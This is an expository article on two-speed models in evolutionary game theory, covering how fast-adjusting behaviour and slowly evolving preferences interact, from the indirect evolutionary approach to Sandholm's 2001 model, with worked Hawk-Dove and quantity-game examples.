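# Fast behaviour and slow preferences: two-speed models in evolutionary game theory and in learning dynamics

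## Games, preferences and two speeds of change

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population whose members affect one another's success. Biologists developed much of it in the 1970s to explain contests between animals that inherit their behaviour. Economists then adapted it to people, who learn and make choices based on their preferences. Preferences also change, though usually over generations, because some help people prosper more than others do. In a model with both kinds of change, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour affects who prospers, and this in turn determines which preferences become common. Economists who study this feedback have mostly simplified it by assuming that behaviour changes much faster than preferences. This raises the question of when either can be treated as fixed while studying the other.

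### Games and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher expected payoff against the other players' strategies. The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

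Players may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a classroom contest in which each student writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone writes 0. In experiments the average is near 30, so the winning number is about 20, and a student who has reasoned all the way to 0 loses. If the class plays repeatedly and sees the results, the numbers fall toward 0, so the students approach equilibrium over time.

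In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. The value of such a game is the most that one player can guarantee herself whatever the other does, which is also the least the other can hold her to. Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020) base their analysis of learning on this value in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*.

The standard example in biology is the Hawk-Dove game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out in general form. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or the other backs down, and an injury costs C. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average payoffs to the animal on the left are:

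| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Now suppose that members of a large population meet at random. The population share of an action is the fraction of members who use it. If h is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a Dove earns 1 − h. These payoffs are equal when h is one half, which is the population's equilibrium. No member needs to toss a coin, because half of them can always play Hawk and the other half Dove.

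### Two ways for a population to move

The best-known equation for how shares change is the replicator dynamic:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x))

Here xᵢ is the share of action i, the prime marks a rate of change over time, Fᵢ(x) is the payoff to action i at the current shares, and F̄(x) is the average payoff in the population. The percentage growth rate of an action's share therefore equals its payoff minus the average payoff. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) presents the equation as a selection process, in which births and deaths can change the shares. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2014) derives the same equation from imitation. Now and then a person looks at another chosen at random and, if the other earns more, copies that person's action with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Under either interpretation,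 an action that has died out never returns, because nobody who plays it is left to reproduce or be copied.

The best-response dynamic describes people who optimise:

x′ = BR(x) − x

BR(x) is a best response to the current shares. Members of the population occasionally reconsider and switch to whichever action is best at that moment, even if nobody is using it yet. Ely and Sandholm (2004), in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, explain that the −x term arises because everyone is equally likely to be reconsidering, so each action loses users in proportion to its share. When several actions tie for best, BR(x) is no longer a single point, and the population may have more than one possible path from the same start.

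In the Hawk-Dove game, the best-response dynamic and the replicator dynamic both move a population from one tenth Hawks toward one half. Under the best-response dynamic, the share of Hawks, h, follows h′ = 1 − h until it reaches one half after about 0.59 units of time, and then stays there. Under the replicator dynamic, h follows h′ = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h) and slows down as it approaches one half.

### Fitness and preference

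In both equations, the same payoff guides what people do and measures how well they do. Models of preference evolution separate these roles. Fitness, which economists also call material payoff, is the payoff that determines whether a trait spreads. A preference is the payoff function that a player acts on, and it may differ from fitness.

Suppose a person gets a private pleasure worth 0.4 from playing Hawk. When 60% of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's fitness is 0.2 and a Dove's is 0.4. The person values Hawk at 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and Dove at 0.4, and so plays Hawk. The pleasure affects the choice but adds nothing to the person's fitness. Sandholm (1998), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, calls such a private liking a bias. Sandholm's 2001 model, discussed in a later section, builds on this idea.

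Sandholm also gives the usual reason for expecting behaviour to change faster than preferences. A person can switch actions at once, but the mix of preferences in a population changes only as some members leave and others replace them. This argument is based on how the two processes work, not on measurement, and its strength depends on how preferences pass from one person to another. It is strong for tastes that children inherit from parents, but would be weaker for tastes that adults pick up from successful colleagues, which might change nearly as fast as habits.

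### Replacing the fast variable by its resting point

Separation of timescales means that one quantity changes so much faster than another that it nearly settles before the other moves. The simplest case has two equations:

x′ = y − x

y′ = −εx

Here x is behaviour and y is preference. Behaviour moves toward preference at a rate equal to the gap between them. Preference falls slowly, at a rate εx, where ε is small. If y were constant, x would settle at x = y. The shortcut is to assume that x already equals y. Substituting y for x in the equation for preference leaves a single equation, y′ = −εy, whose solution starting from y = 1 is e^(−εt).

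With ε = 0.01, x(0) = 0 and y(0) = 1, the exact solution gives x = 0.63 and y = 0.996 at time 1. At time 5, x is 0.963 and y is 0.960, so x has come within 1% of y while y has fallen only about 4%. Both then decline together, with x slightly above y because x lags behind y as y falls. The gap settles at about 1% of y, roughly the size of ε. The shortcut gives y = 0.951 at time 5 and 0.368 at time 100, compared with exact values of 0.960 and 0.368.

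With ε = 1, the shortcut is badly wrong. It gives a y that declines smoothly and never reaches zero, but the true y crosses zero at about time 2.4 and then oscillates, because x is still large when y reaches zero.

The general result, a theorem of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, is that one may replace the fast variable by its resting point if that point is unique and stable for each value of the slow variable and moves continuously as the slow variable changes. Bockmayr (2014), in *Singular perturbation theory*, states the theorem in roughly this form. Lobry, Sari and Touhami (1998), in *On Tykhonov's theorem for convergence of solutions of slow and fast systems*, allow for several resting points, as long as the one in question is isolated from the others and the fast variable starts close enough to be drawn to it. They also correct the original theorem by noting that the range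 from which the fast variable returns to rest must not shrink to nothing as the slow variable moves. Tikhonov believed that stability at each value of the slow variable was enough, and later mathematicians added this condition.

When the conditions hold and ε is small, the solution has two phases. In a short first phase, the fast variable approaches its resting point while the slow one hardly moves. After that, the slow variable moves while the fast one stays near its resting point. The approximation is accurate over any fixed span of slow time for which the simplified equation has a solution. It remains accurate for all time if the slow variable also approaches a stable resting point, as y does in the example.

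Suppose everyone in the Hawk-Dove population has the liking of 0.4 for Hawk. Behaviour then settles at 70% Hawks, where the liking exactly offsets Hawk's lower fitness. A few people without the liking arrive and play Dove. Their fitness is 0.3, against an average of about 0.02 for the rest, so their share grows. While that share is below 30%, the others play Hawk more often and the total stays at 70% Hawks. Above 30%, everyone with the liking already plays Hawk, so the share of Hawks falls as the newcomers increase, until Hawks and newcomers each make up half the population. Hawks and Doves are then equally fit and selection stops, although half the population still has the liking. At every stage, total behaviour has one stable resting point, which moves without a jump. A model of the slow change can therefore write behaviour as a function of preferences and leave out how people learned it.

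Tikhonov's theorem does not strictly cover this example if people follow the best-response dynamic. Lobry and colleagues assume that the fast equation changes continuously and has only one solution from each starting point, but best responses switch abruptly and can allow several solutions from the same point. Game theorists therefore need separate proofs that behaviour settles. As Leslie and colleagues recount, Harris (1998) and Hofbauer and Sorin (2006) provided one for two-player zero-sum games. They showed that, under the best-response dynamic, the sum of what each player could gain by moving to a best response shrinks as e^(−t), so less than 1% of it remains after five units of time.

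In other games and under other dynamics, behaviour is not guaranteed to settle, however fast it adjusts. Sandholm shows that in standard rock-paper-scissors the best-response dynamic leads to equal shares of the three actions, but the replicator dynamic circles around that point forever. If people imitate, their behaviour could therefore change a thousand times faster than their tastes evolve and still not settle on a value to put into the slow equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund report more generally that every reasonable adjustment process fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games.

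A resting point can also disappear. Suppose the fast equation is x′ = y + 3x − x³, with x starting at its resting point near −1.73 and y rising slowly from 0. As y reaches 2, the resting point reaches x = −1, merges with an unstable one and disappears. On the slow time scale, x then jumps instantly to the only remaining resting point, x = 2. The shortcut works before and after the jump, but a smooth description of x fails at the jump itself. Sandholm found jumps of this kind in coordination games, in which an action becomes more attractive as more people choose it.

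According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), work on evolving preferences typically assumes that behaviour adjusts infinitely fast relative to preferences, so strategies are already at equilibrium by the time preferences evolve.

### Inherited tastes, lasting differences and learned estimates

The meaning of "preference" varies among papers that rely on or borrow this reasoning. In Sandholm's work, on the basic biological reading, a preference is an inherited taste that each person keeps for life, while differences in fitness change the distribution of tastes in the population.

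Ely and Sandholm study people with different payoff functions. Each person's preferences and the mix of preferences stay fixed, and only behaviour changes. In the two equations above, this means holding y constant and studying x. They regard this as groundwork because they think a theory of how preferences evolve should ideally start from an account of how people with diverse but fixed preferences adjust their behaviour.

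The comparison with learning algorithms involves a different kind of quantity, the value estimate, which is a player's current estimate of discounted future reward. Players need one in games with several states, where an action earns a reward now and also affects which state comes next. Ozdaglar and colleagues have players revise these estimates more slowly than their beliefs about the opponent. They cite evolutionary game theory as a precedent, viewing the estimates as "slowly evolving player preferences". *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) had already drawn the same connection.

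A value estimate changes within a single player during play, while the rewards and the weight the player gives to the future stay fixed. There is no selection among players, because a player with a poor estimate survives and corrects it. The estimate can also be wrong, since each way of playing has a true value, whereas a person who enjoys playing Hawk loses fitness by doing so but is not mistaken about enjoying it.

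## From 1992: selecting preferences while behaviour is assumed to have settled

In some games, unlike the Hawk example, a person can gain fitness by wanting something other than fitness, because other people notice this and behave differently. A seller who would angrily refuse any low offer, even at a loss, may receive better offers than a seller who would accept anything profitable. The economist Thomas Schelling described such advantages in 1960, but it was still an open question whether these preferences could spread through a population and last.

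Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a method for studying the selection of preferences in 1992. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied it to people who harm those who have harmed them, even when it is too late to prevent the damage. Güth argued that players with an incentive to retaliate reproduce more successfully than players without one. The 1995 paper also named the method the indirect evolutionary approach. Selection is indirect because it acts on preferences only through the behaviour they produce.

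### Four steps, with learning left out

An analysis of this kind has four steps:

1. Fix the mix of preferences in the population.
2. Pair people at random, and let each pair play an equilibrium of the game as their own preferences define it.
3. Score what they did by fitness.
4. Let the preferences that earned more fitness become more common, and return to the first step.

Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt illustrate the method with a game of trust in *From Teleology to Evolution*. With one choice of numbers, the first mover can either keep a safe 0.4, which leaves the second mover with nothing, or trust the second mover. A trusted second mover can either reward the first mover, so that the first mover gets 1 and the second gets 0.6, or exploit the first mover, who then gets nothing while the second gets 1. Some people have a conscience strong enough to make exploitation feel worth less than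 0.6, so they reward the first mover. Like a bias, the conscience adds nothing to their fitness.

If first movers can recognise a conscience, they trust only people who have one. As second movers, those people earn 0.6 and everyone else earns nothing, so conscience spreads. If nobody can recognise it, first movers trust everyone as long as more than 40% of the population have a conscience. Second movers without a conscience then exploit that trust and earn 1, while those with one earn 0.6, so the share with a conscience falls to 40%. Below that level first movers trust nobody, and having a conscience makes no difference to fitness.

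The second step assumes the separation of speeds without stating it. None of the four steps contains an equation for learning or a ratio of two speeds. Players reach equilibrium before their fitness is calculated, which is the shortcut of replacing a fast variable by its resting point. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives two reasons for allowing this. Players may see each other's preferences and work out the equilibrium, or they may play for several rounds and learn to reach it. In the second case, the assumption "may not be wildly inaccurate" as long as evolution is slower than learning.

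The shortcut also requires each pair of preferences to have a single equilibrium. If there are several, the third step cannot assign a fitness until the model specifies which one the players reach. Heifetz and colleagues therefore assume there is only one. They add that the alternative is a theory of how players select an equilibrium, or a model that describes the adjustment explicitly, as Sandholm's did in 2001.

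### A worked example with two suppliers

Two players each choose a quantity to supply, and the price is 1 minus the total. Player i's fitness is

aᵢ(1 − aᵢ − aⱼ)

where aᵢ is that player's quantity and aⱼ is the rival's. Player i does not maximise this, however, but

aᵢ(1 − aᵢ − aⱼ) + bᵢaᵢ

The bias bᵢ is a private liking for each unit supplied. The model is that of Heifetz and colleagues, with its two constants set to 1. They interpret the bias as optimism, meaning that a player with a positive bias overestimates the return to supplying more.

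Player i's best response is (1 + bᵢ − aⱼ)/2. If the players see each other's biases, both best responses must hold at once, and solving the two equations together gives

aᵢ = (1 + 2bᵢ − bⱼ)/3

A player's own bias therefore raises her quantity and lowers her rival's. Substituting the quantities into the fitness formula gives fitness as a function of the two biases alone:

(1 + 2bᵢ − bⱼ)(1 − bᵢ − bⱼ)/9

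| Biases | Quantities | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| 0.25 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.063 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.467 and 0.267 | 0.124 and 0.071 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.08 and 0.08 |

Against an unbiased rival, the best bias is 1/4. It raises the player's fitness from 1/9 to 1/8 because the rival sees that the player will supply aggressively and cuts its own supply from 1/3 to 1/4. As biased players become more common, they meet each other more often. The best bias against a rival with bias bⱼ is (1 − bⱼ)/4, so the two biases are equal only when both are 1/5. Once everyone has a bias of 1/5, each player earns 0.08, less than the 0.111 each would earn if both were unbiased. An unbiased newcomer would earn even less, 0.071.

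Selection brings the population to this point as well as keeping it there. Suppose biases initially range from −0.2 to 0.5. Every bias below 0.125 or above 0.3 earns less than some other bias, whatever the rival's bias, so it dies out. Among the biases that remain, those below 0.175 or above about 0.219 then die out for the same reason. Repeating the argument narrows the range to 0.2. Heifetz and colleagues prove that the argument works for any initial distribution that includes every bias in the range, and for any regular selection process in which fitter biases always grow faster.

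They explain this by separating two effects of a bias. The direct effect is that its owner no longer plays the fitness-maximising response. A small bias reduces fitness very little in this way, because fitness is nearly flat around its maximum. The indirect effect is that the rival behaves differently, and this change grows in proportion to the bias. In a companion paper, they found that some distortion of preferences benefits its owner in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions.

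The distortion that evolves depends on which family of distortions the modeller allows. Heifetz and colleagues also study a weaker interaction in which players differ in how much they care about the rival's payoff. If fitness is aᵢ(1 − aᵢ − 0.3aⱼ), the population ends up mildly spiteful, putting a weight of about −0.13 on the rival's fitness. If players instead differ in their bias toward supplying more, the same fitness function leads to a small positive bias of 0.02.

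### When the rival cannot respond

Now suppose that nobody can see biases and that the rival, expecting an ordinary opponent, stays at 1/3. A player with bias b supplies 1/3 + b/2, and her fitness is

(1/3 + b/2)(1/3 − b/2) = 1/9 − b²/4

Only the direct effect of a bias remains, so any bias, positive or negative, now lowers fitness by b²/4. The bias of 1/4 that raised fitness to 0.125 lowers it to about 0.095.

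The difference between the two cases depends on how long the rival has to respond, as well as on whether the rival can see the bias. Suppose two players start at quantities of 1/3 each, take turns choosing best responses, and see only each other's quantities. One has a bias of 1/4. She raises her quantity to 0.458, which at first gives her a fitness of 0.095. The rival then cuts back to 0.271, and her fitness rises to 0.124. Further rounds bring them to 0.5 and 0.25, the same quantities as when the rival could see the bias from the start. A bias can therefore raise fitness without anyone observing preferences, if the rival faces the same player long enough to respond.

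Suppose the rival stays at 1/3 for part of their time together, after which both players jump to equilibrium. Compared with an unbiased player, the biased player loses 1/64 in the first part and gains 1/72 in the second. Her bias benefits her overall only if the rival responds before about 47% of their time together has passed.

Even fast learning does not make a visible bias profitable if partners keep changing. In a large population that rematches after every round, a supplier can learn the average quantity but not the habits of her next partner. One biased player hardly affects that average, so her partners still supply about 1/3 and her bias lowers her payoff by b²/4, however quickly everyone learns. The usual statement that behaviour changes faster than preferences applies both to this case and to pairs that stay together. A visible bias raises a player's payoff only if behaviour settles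 within each pair, which is a much stronger requirement than settling within a generation.

The stable bias shrinks gradually as players see each other's biases less often. If they see them in a fraction p of encounters and know only the population's mix in the rest, the formula of Heifetz and colleagues gives a stable bias of 2p/(9 + p), which is positive for any p above 0. The bias is 0.2 when p = 1, about 0.105 when p = 0.5, and about 0.022 when p = 0.1.

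DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, raise a different objection to the second step. They argue that it artificially restricts players to equilibria of their own preferences, when evolution could also produce players who follow some other rule. In the quantity game, for example, a rigid player who always supplies 0.4 earns the same 0.08 as everyone else in a population with a bias of 1/5, so rigid players can become more common by chance. Against them, an unbiased player earns 0.09 and a biased one only 0.08, because a rigid player does not supply less when its rival is biased. Once rigid players make up about 47% of the population, unbiased players earn more than biased ones on average, and the bias of 1/5 is no longer stable.

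### All possible preferences

In 2001, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied unobserved preferences without restricting them to a family such as biases or spite. They proved that when selection acts on the fitness of what people choose, the distribution of play in the population must be a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness. The reasoning follows the b²/4 calculation. If the population played anything else, some action would yield more fitness against the others' behaviour. A newcomer who cared only about fitness would take that action, and nobody could identify the newcomer and respond. The theorem restricts only behaviour, so different preferences can persist as long as they lead to the same play as a concern for fitness would.

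Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, extended the analysis to every degree of observability. In their model each player sees the opponent's preferences with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is. Any preference over the outcomes may enter the population. Their stability test applies to a configuration, which consists of the mix of preferences together with the equilibrium that people with those preferences play. It has three requirements, which Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, carry over to games between separate populations:

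- All preferences present earn the same average fitness.
- If a few people with any new preference arrive, none of the original preferences does worse than the new one.
- Behaviour after their arrival stays as close as desired to what it was before, provided the newcomers are rare enough.

This kind of stability is static. Heifetz and colleagues point out that it shows a population can resist occasional newcomers, but not that selection would bring a population to the stable state from a different one.

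Dekel and colleagues found that when p = 0, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, and every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by changing action) is stable. When p = 1, a stable outcome must instead be efficient. In a symmetric game, this means that no other strategy earns more fitness when both players use it.

The second result differs from that of the quantity game, where fully visible biases settled at a fitness of 0.08 even though two players who each supplied 1/4 would earn 0.125. The difference arises because more preferences are now available. Suppose a few people who are indifferent among all outcomes join the population with a bias of 1/5. Any action is a best response for them, so it is an equilibrium for them to supply 0.4 when they meet the original players and 1/4 when they meet each other. They earn 0.08 in the first kind of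 meeting and 0.125 in the second, so their average fitness is higher than that of the original players. Game theorists call this device, which Arthur Robson introduced in 1990, a secret handshake.

The assumption that behaviour has settled is a strong one for the handshake. In equilibrium, indifferent people can supply 1/4 to each other and 0.4 to everyone else, but best-response learning would not lead them to do so, since every action is equally good for them. The efficiency result therefore shows what newcomers could do to a population, but is less convincing as a prediction of what they would learn to do.

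Dekel and colleagues also showed that, for outcomes in which nobody randomises, efficiency remains necessary when p is close to 1 and Nash equilibrium remains necessary when p is close to 0. But a strict equilibrium that is stable at p = 0 can lose its stability as soon as people have any chance of seeing each other's preferences. Tu and Juang give an example using a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. At first everyone defects. Then a few indifferent people arrive, who cooperate when they see one of their own kind and otherwise defect. Against the original population they earn 1, like everyone else. When two of them meet, each cooperates with probability p, and their average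 fitness is 1 + 3p − p². With p = 0.1 that is 1.29, so the newcomers spread even though they usually fail to recognise each other.

In *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, Pardo (2017) traced the instability to the quality of the signal. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, a signal of the opponent's preferences is always correct, and it can destabilise a strict equilibrium even if it arrives very rarely. Pardo allowed the signal to be wrong and found that if it is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often the signal arrives.

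### When like meets like

These results all assume that people meet at random. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull dropped this assumption in 2013 while keeping preferences unobserved. They let people meet others of their own type more often than chance would imply, as happens among relatives or neighbours who share an upbringing. With σ for the probability that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type, the preference that succeeds is one they called *Homo moralis*:

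u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the fitness from playing x against y. The first term is the player's own fitness. The second is the fitness the player would get if the partner did the same, a test that Alger and Weibull associated with the philosopher Immanuel Kant. The weight κ is the degree of morality, and the stable value is κ = σ.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose everyone plays y and a few newcomers play x. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and earns π(x, x). Otherwise she meets an original member and earns π(x, y). Her average fitness is therefore (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x). Original members with κ = σ already maximise this expression, so no newcomer can do better by playing a different action.

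In the quantity game, two players with this preference each supply 1/(3 + κ). They supply 1/3 and earn 0.111 when κ = 0, and supply 0.286 and earn 0.122 when κ = 1/2. When κ = 1, they earn 0.125, the efficient payoff. Assortative matching thus makes everyone better off than selfish players, whereas visible biases made everyone worse off. It also doesn't require rivals to observe or react to a player's preferences. Behaviour must still settle before selection acts, but each person need only respond to the population as a whole, and fast learning among changing partners can achieve this.

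### Faking a useful preference

If a visible preference is valuable, people may gain by displaying it without having it. Someone who appears to have a conscience, for example, can win people's trust and then exploit them. Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001. Robson and Samuelson developed it a decade later, arguing that a blush or a tightening of the lips, and its connection with a real emotion, are products of evolution. A model that assumes preferences are visible leaves out how that connection evolved, which is what most needs explaining.

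One reply is that faking a bias lowers a player's payoff. Heifetz and colleagues let each player in the quantity game send a signal of her bias, and subtract c times the square of the gap between the signal and the truth from her payoff. Signals and biases evolve together. With c = 1, the population settles at a true bias of 0.163 and a displayed one of 0.204. With c = 0.1, the true bias falls to 0.062 while the displayed one rises to 0.215. Everybody exaggerates, but in equilibrium players can infer the true bias from the displayed one. As c approaches zero, so does the true bias.

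The ability to recognise trustworthy partners can evolve too. In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) let some people acquire this ability at a cost C. In their trust game, each player gets a safe payoff s if the first mover does not trust, and r if the second mover rewards trust. Suppose s = 0.2, r = 0.6 and C = 0.05, and enough people are trustworthy that the uninformed trust strangers. Detection is then worth its cost only while less than half the population is trustworthy, and trustworthy people do better than exploiters only while more than half the population can tell the two apart. When both shares are above one half, detection declines, and exploiters then multiply until detection is worthwhile again. The two shares keep circling one half and never settle, although behaviour is at equilibrium at every moment.

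Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, give a more general reply. Each person in their model has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. In this extreme form of deception, the deceiver sees the victim's preferences perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if both have the same level, the two see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

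Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, even when deception is easy and reduces fitness only slightly. The reason is again a secret handshake. People of equal sophistication cannot deceive each other, so a newcomer can match the level of an existing type, imitate its behaviour toward everyone else, and play efficiently with other newcomers.

For games in which players can punish a partner who deviates, Heller and Mohlin show that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the most a player could gain by deviating from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the smallest ratio, across the higher cognitive levels, of the cost of a level to the probability that a player at that level deceives one at the lowest level.

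In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. Suppose that the only higher level costs 0.6 and deceives the simplest people half the time. The effective cost is 1.2, which is less than 2, so deceivers can invade a population of cooperators. If the level cost 1.2 instead, the effective cost would be 2.4 and cooperation would be stable. In the first case no outcome is stable, since mutual cooperation is the only efficient one. A static test then cannot show what happens to preferences, which might cycle as they do in the model of Güth and colleagues.

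This answers part of Samuelson's objection. The ability to hide preferences now evolves and carries a fitness penalty, and mimicry sometimes succeeds. But in the main model, two people of equal sophistication still see each other's preferences perfectly and immediately play an equilibrium, and the efficiency result depends on that. Heller and Mohlin relax perfect observation only in an extension.

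### Choosing whom to play with

People with useful preferences might also protect themselves by choosing their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), preferences determine both who pairs with whom and how each pair plays. A population is at rest when every pair plays an equilibrium and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners and play an equilibrium together. Partners can use a shared random device, such as a coin toss, to decide who takes which role.

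When people can see each other's preferences, neither pure selfishness nor a pure concern for the pair's total fitness is certain to prevail. Selfish pairs can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium, while people who care only about the total can be exploited. For example, a pair's total fitness might be highest when one person leads and earns 5 while the other follows and earns 2. Someone who cares only about the total is content to follow every time, so a partner who always leads will outcompete them.

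Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems. People with *morally constrained selfish* preferences put efficient play first, then want as much as possible for themselves. If one of them gets only 2, she can find another of her kind and toss a coin for the lead, which gives each an average of 3.5. People with *parochial efficient* preferences get utility only from partners of their own type, and with those partners they maximise the total payoff. They end up paired with each other, so nobody outside the group can exploit them.

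Only the parochial preference keeps its advantage when people cannot see each other's types and must go by public labels. If a morally constrained selfish person proposes a fair arrangement to a stranger, someone of another type may accept it and then behave differently, and that risk can keep her in a bad match. A parochial person gets nothing from partners of other types in any case, so she loses nothing by proposing to a stranger. Dekel and colleagues had found that efficient preferences lose their advantage when nobody can see them. Alger and Weibull had needed to assume a degree of assortative matching, whereas in Wang and Wu's model the preferences themselves produce it.

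This result depends more on the separation of speeds than those of the earlier models did. Pairing and play must both have settled before selection begins, and Wang and Wu treat the search for partners as frictionless. They analyse the resting points but describe only informally how a population might reach them, with people learning from seeing who leaves whom and gradually refining the labels they go by. If finding a suitable partner took a large part of a lifetime, a parochial person would spend much of her life in matches she does not value, and she would no longer be guaranteed to do at least as well as everyone else.

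## 2001: Sandholm's model of fast behaviour and slow preferences

Wang and Wu's model, like most of the earlier models, has no equation for the path a population takes to its resting point. Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, attributes this gap to multiple equilibria, which leave fitness undefined. Sandholm, in the version published in 2001, avoided this problem by modelling how behaviour adjusts as well as how preferences evolve. If there are several equilibria in his model, the population is at the one its behaviour has been tracking.

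Sandholm's players learn only how many people choose each action and never see anyone's preferences, so a bias brings none of the strategic advantages it would have if others could see it. In the long run, the population behaves as it would have if everyone had inherited an action. Its behaviour takes a different path to that outcome, though, and may jump abruptly along the way.

### Fitness, bias and a threshold

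Everyone in a large population chooses between two actions, A and B, and x is the share who choose A. The fitness of A is φA(x) and the fitness of B is φB(x). A person with a bias α toward A, which can be negative, compares φA(x) + α with φB(x).

The bias density f(α) describes how common each bias is, and F(θ) is the share of people whose bias is at least θ. Everyone faces the same two fitnesses, so the people who choose A are the ones who like it most, and a single threshold θ describes behaviour. People with a bias of θ or more choose A and everyone else chooses B, so the share who choose A is x = F(θ).

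Sandholm locates the threshold with an indifference function:

I(x) = φB(x) − φA(x)

This is B's fitness advantage when a share x choose A, so it is also the bias that would leave a person indifferent between the two actions. Behaviour is in equilibrium when

θ = I(F(θ))

If the threshold were below I(F(θ)), people with biases between the two numbers would be choosing A while preferring B, and they would switch.

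The last ingredient is the game's alignment, which measures how much A gains on B in fitness as more people choose A. It equals φA′(x) − φB′(x), and Sandholm writes it as Λ(θ) when the threshold is θ. The alignment is positive in a coordination game and negative in an equilibration game, where an action becomes less attractive as more people choose it. In both kinds of game, which action is fitter depends on how many people choose A.

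Suppose two people meet at random and each earns 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Then φA(x) = x, φB(x) = 1 − x, I(x) = 1 − 2x and Λ = 2. If 40% choose A, the fitness of A is 0.4 and that of B is 0.6, so a person needs a bias of at least 0.2 to choose A. If each person instead earns 1 for choosing different actions and 0 otherwise, then I(x) = 2x − 1 and Λ = −2. The Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4 has this same indifference function, with Hawk as action A.

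### The two laws

Selection changes the density of each bias at a percentage rate that depends only on the action to which the bias leads:

(D) f′(α) = gA(x) f(α) if α ≥ θ, and f′(α) = gB(x) f(α) if α < θ

The growth rate is positive for the fitter action and negative for the other, and the two balance so that the population's size stays constant. The replicator dynamic is one example, with gA(x) = (1 − x)(φA(x) − φB(x)). In the coordination game with 40% choosing A, the share of the population holding each bias above 0.2 shrinks by 12% per unit of time, and the share holding each bias below 0.2 grows by 8%. Mild and strong distastes for A spread equally fast because both lead to B.

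The other law concerns behaviour:

(E) θ = I(F(θ)) at every moment

The model uses condition (E) instead of an equation for learning. This condition takes the separation of timescales to its limit by assuming that people readjust their behaviour instantly as selection changes the density.

Sandholm offers other readings of (D) besides biological inheritance. People may pass on the tastes that brought them economic success. Or the mix of preferences may never change, but successful people may interact more often than others, so that f(α) measures how often one meets a person with bias α. The case for treating behaviour as much faster than f is weakest under this last reading, because a person's contacts can change within months.

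### How readjustment adds to selection or works against it

Two things change the share of people choosing A. Selection acts on everyone above the threshold, which would change the share at the rate x gA(x) if the threshold stayed put. Sandholm calls this the primary effect. It is also the whole of the standard evolutionary model, in which people inherit actions and not preferences. The secondary effect comes from people near the threshold, who change their minds as the balance of fitness shifts. When the threshold rises, people drop A at a rate equal to the density there times the speed of the rise. Together,

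x′ = x gA(x) − f(θ) θ′

Condition (E) means that θ = I(x) at all times, so θ′ = −Λ(θ) x′. Substituting this and collecting the terms in x′ gives Sandholm's equation for behaviour:

x′ = x gA(x) / (1 − Λ(θ) f(θ))

In the coordination game, a density of 0.4 at the threshold makes the denominator 0.2, so behaviour changes 5 times as fast as in the standard model. A density of 0.48 makes it 25 times as fast, and the speed grows without limit as the density approaches 0.5. In the mirror-image equilibration game, a density of 0.4 makes the denominator 1.8, so behaviour changes at 0.56 times the standard speed.

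A small change shows why. Suppose selection alone cuts the share choosing A by 1 percentage point in the coordination game. A's relative fitness falls by 0.02, so people with biases just above the threshold now prefer B. With a density of 0.4, they make up 0.8% of the population. Their switch lowers A's relative fitness again, which leads another 0.64% to switch, and so on. The total fall is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5 points. In the equilibration game, each round reverses part of the one before, so the total is 1 − 0.8 + 0.64 − …, or about 0.56 points. Each round equals the previous one multiplied by Λ(θ)f(θ). If this factor reaches 1 in a coordination game, the rounds no longer shrink.

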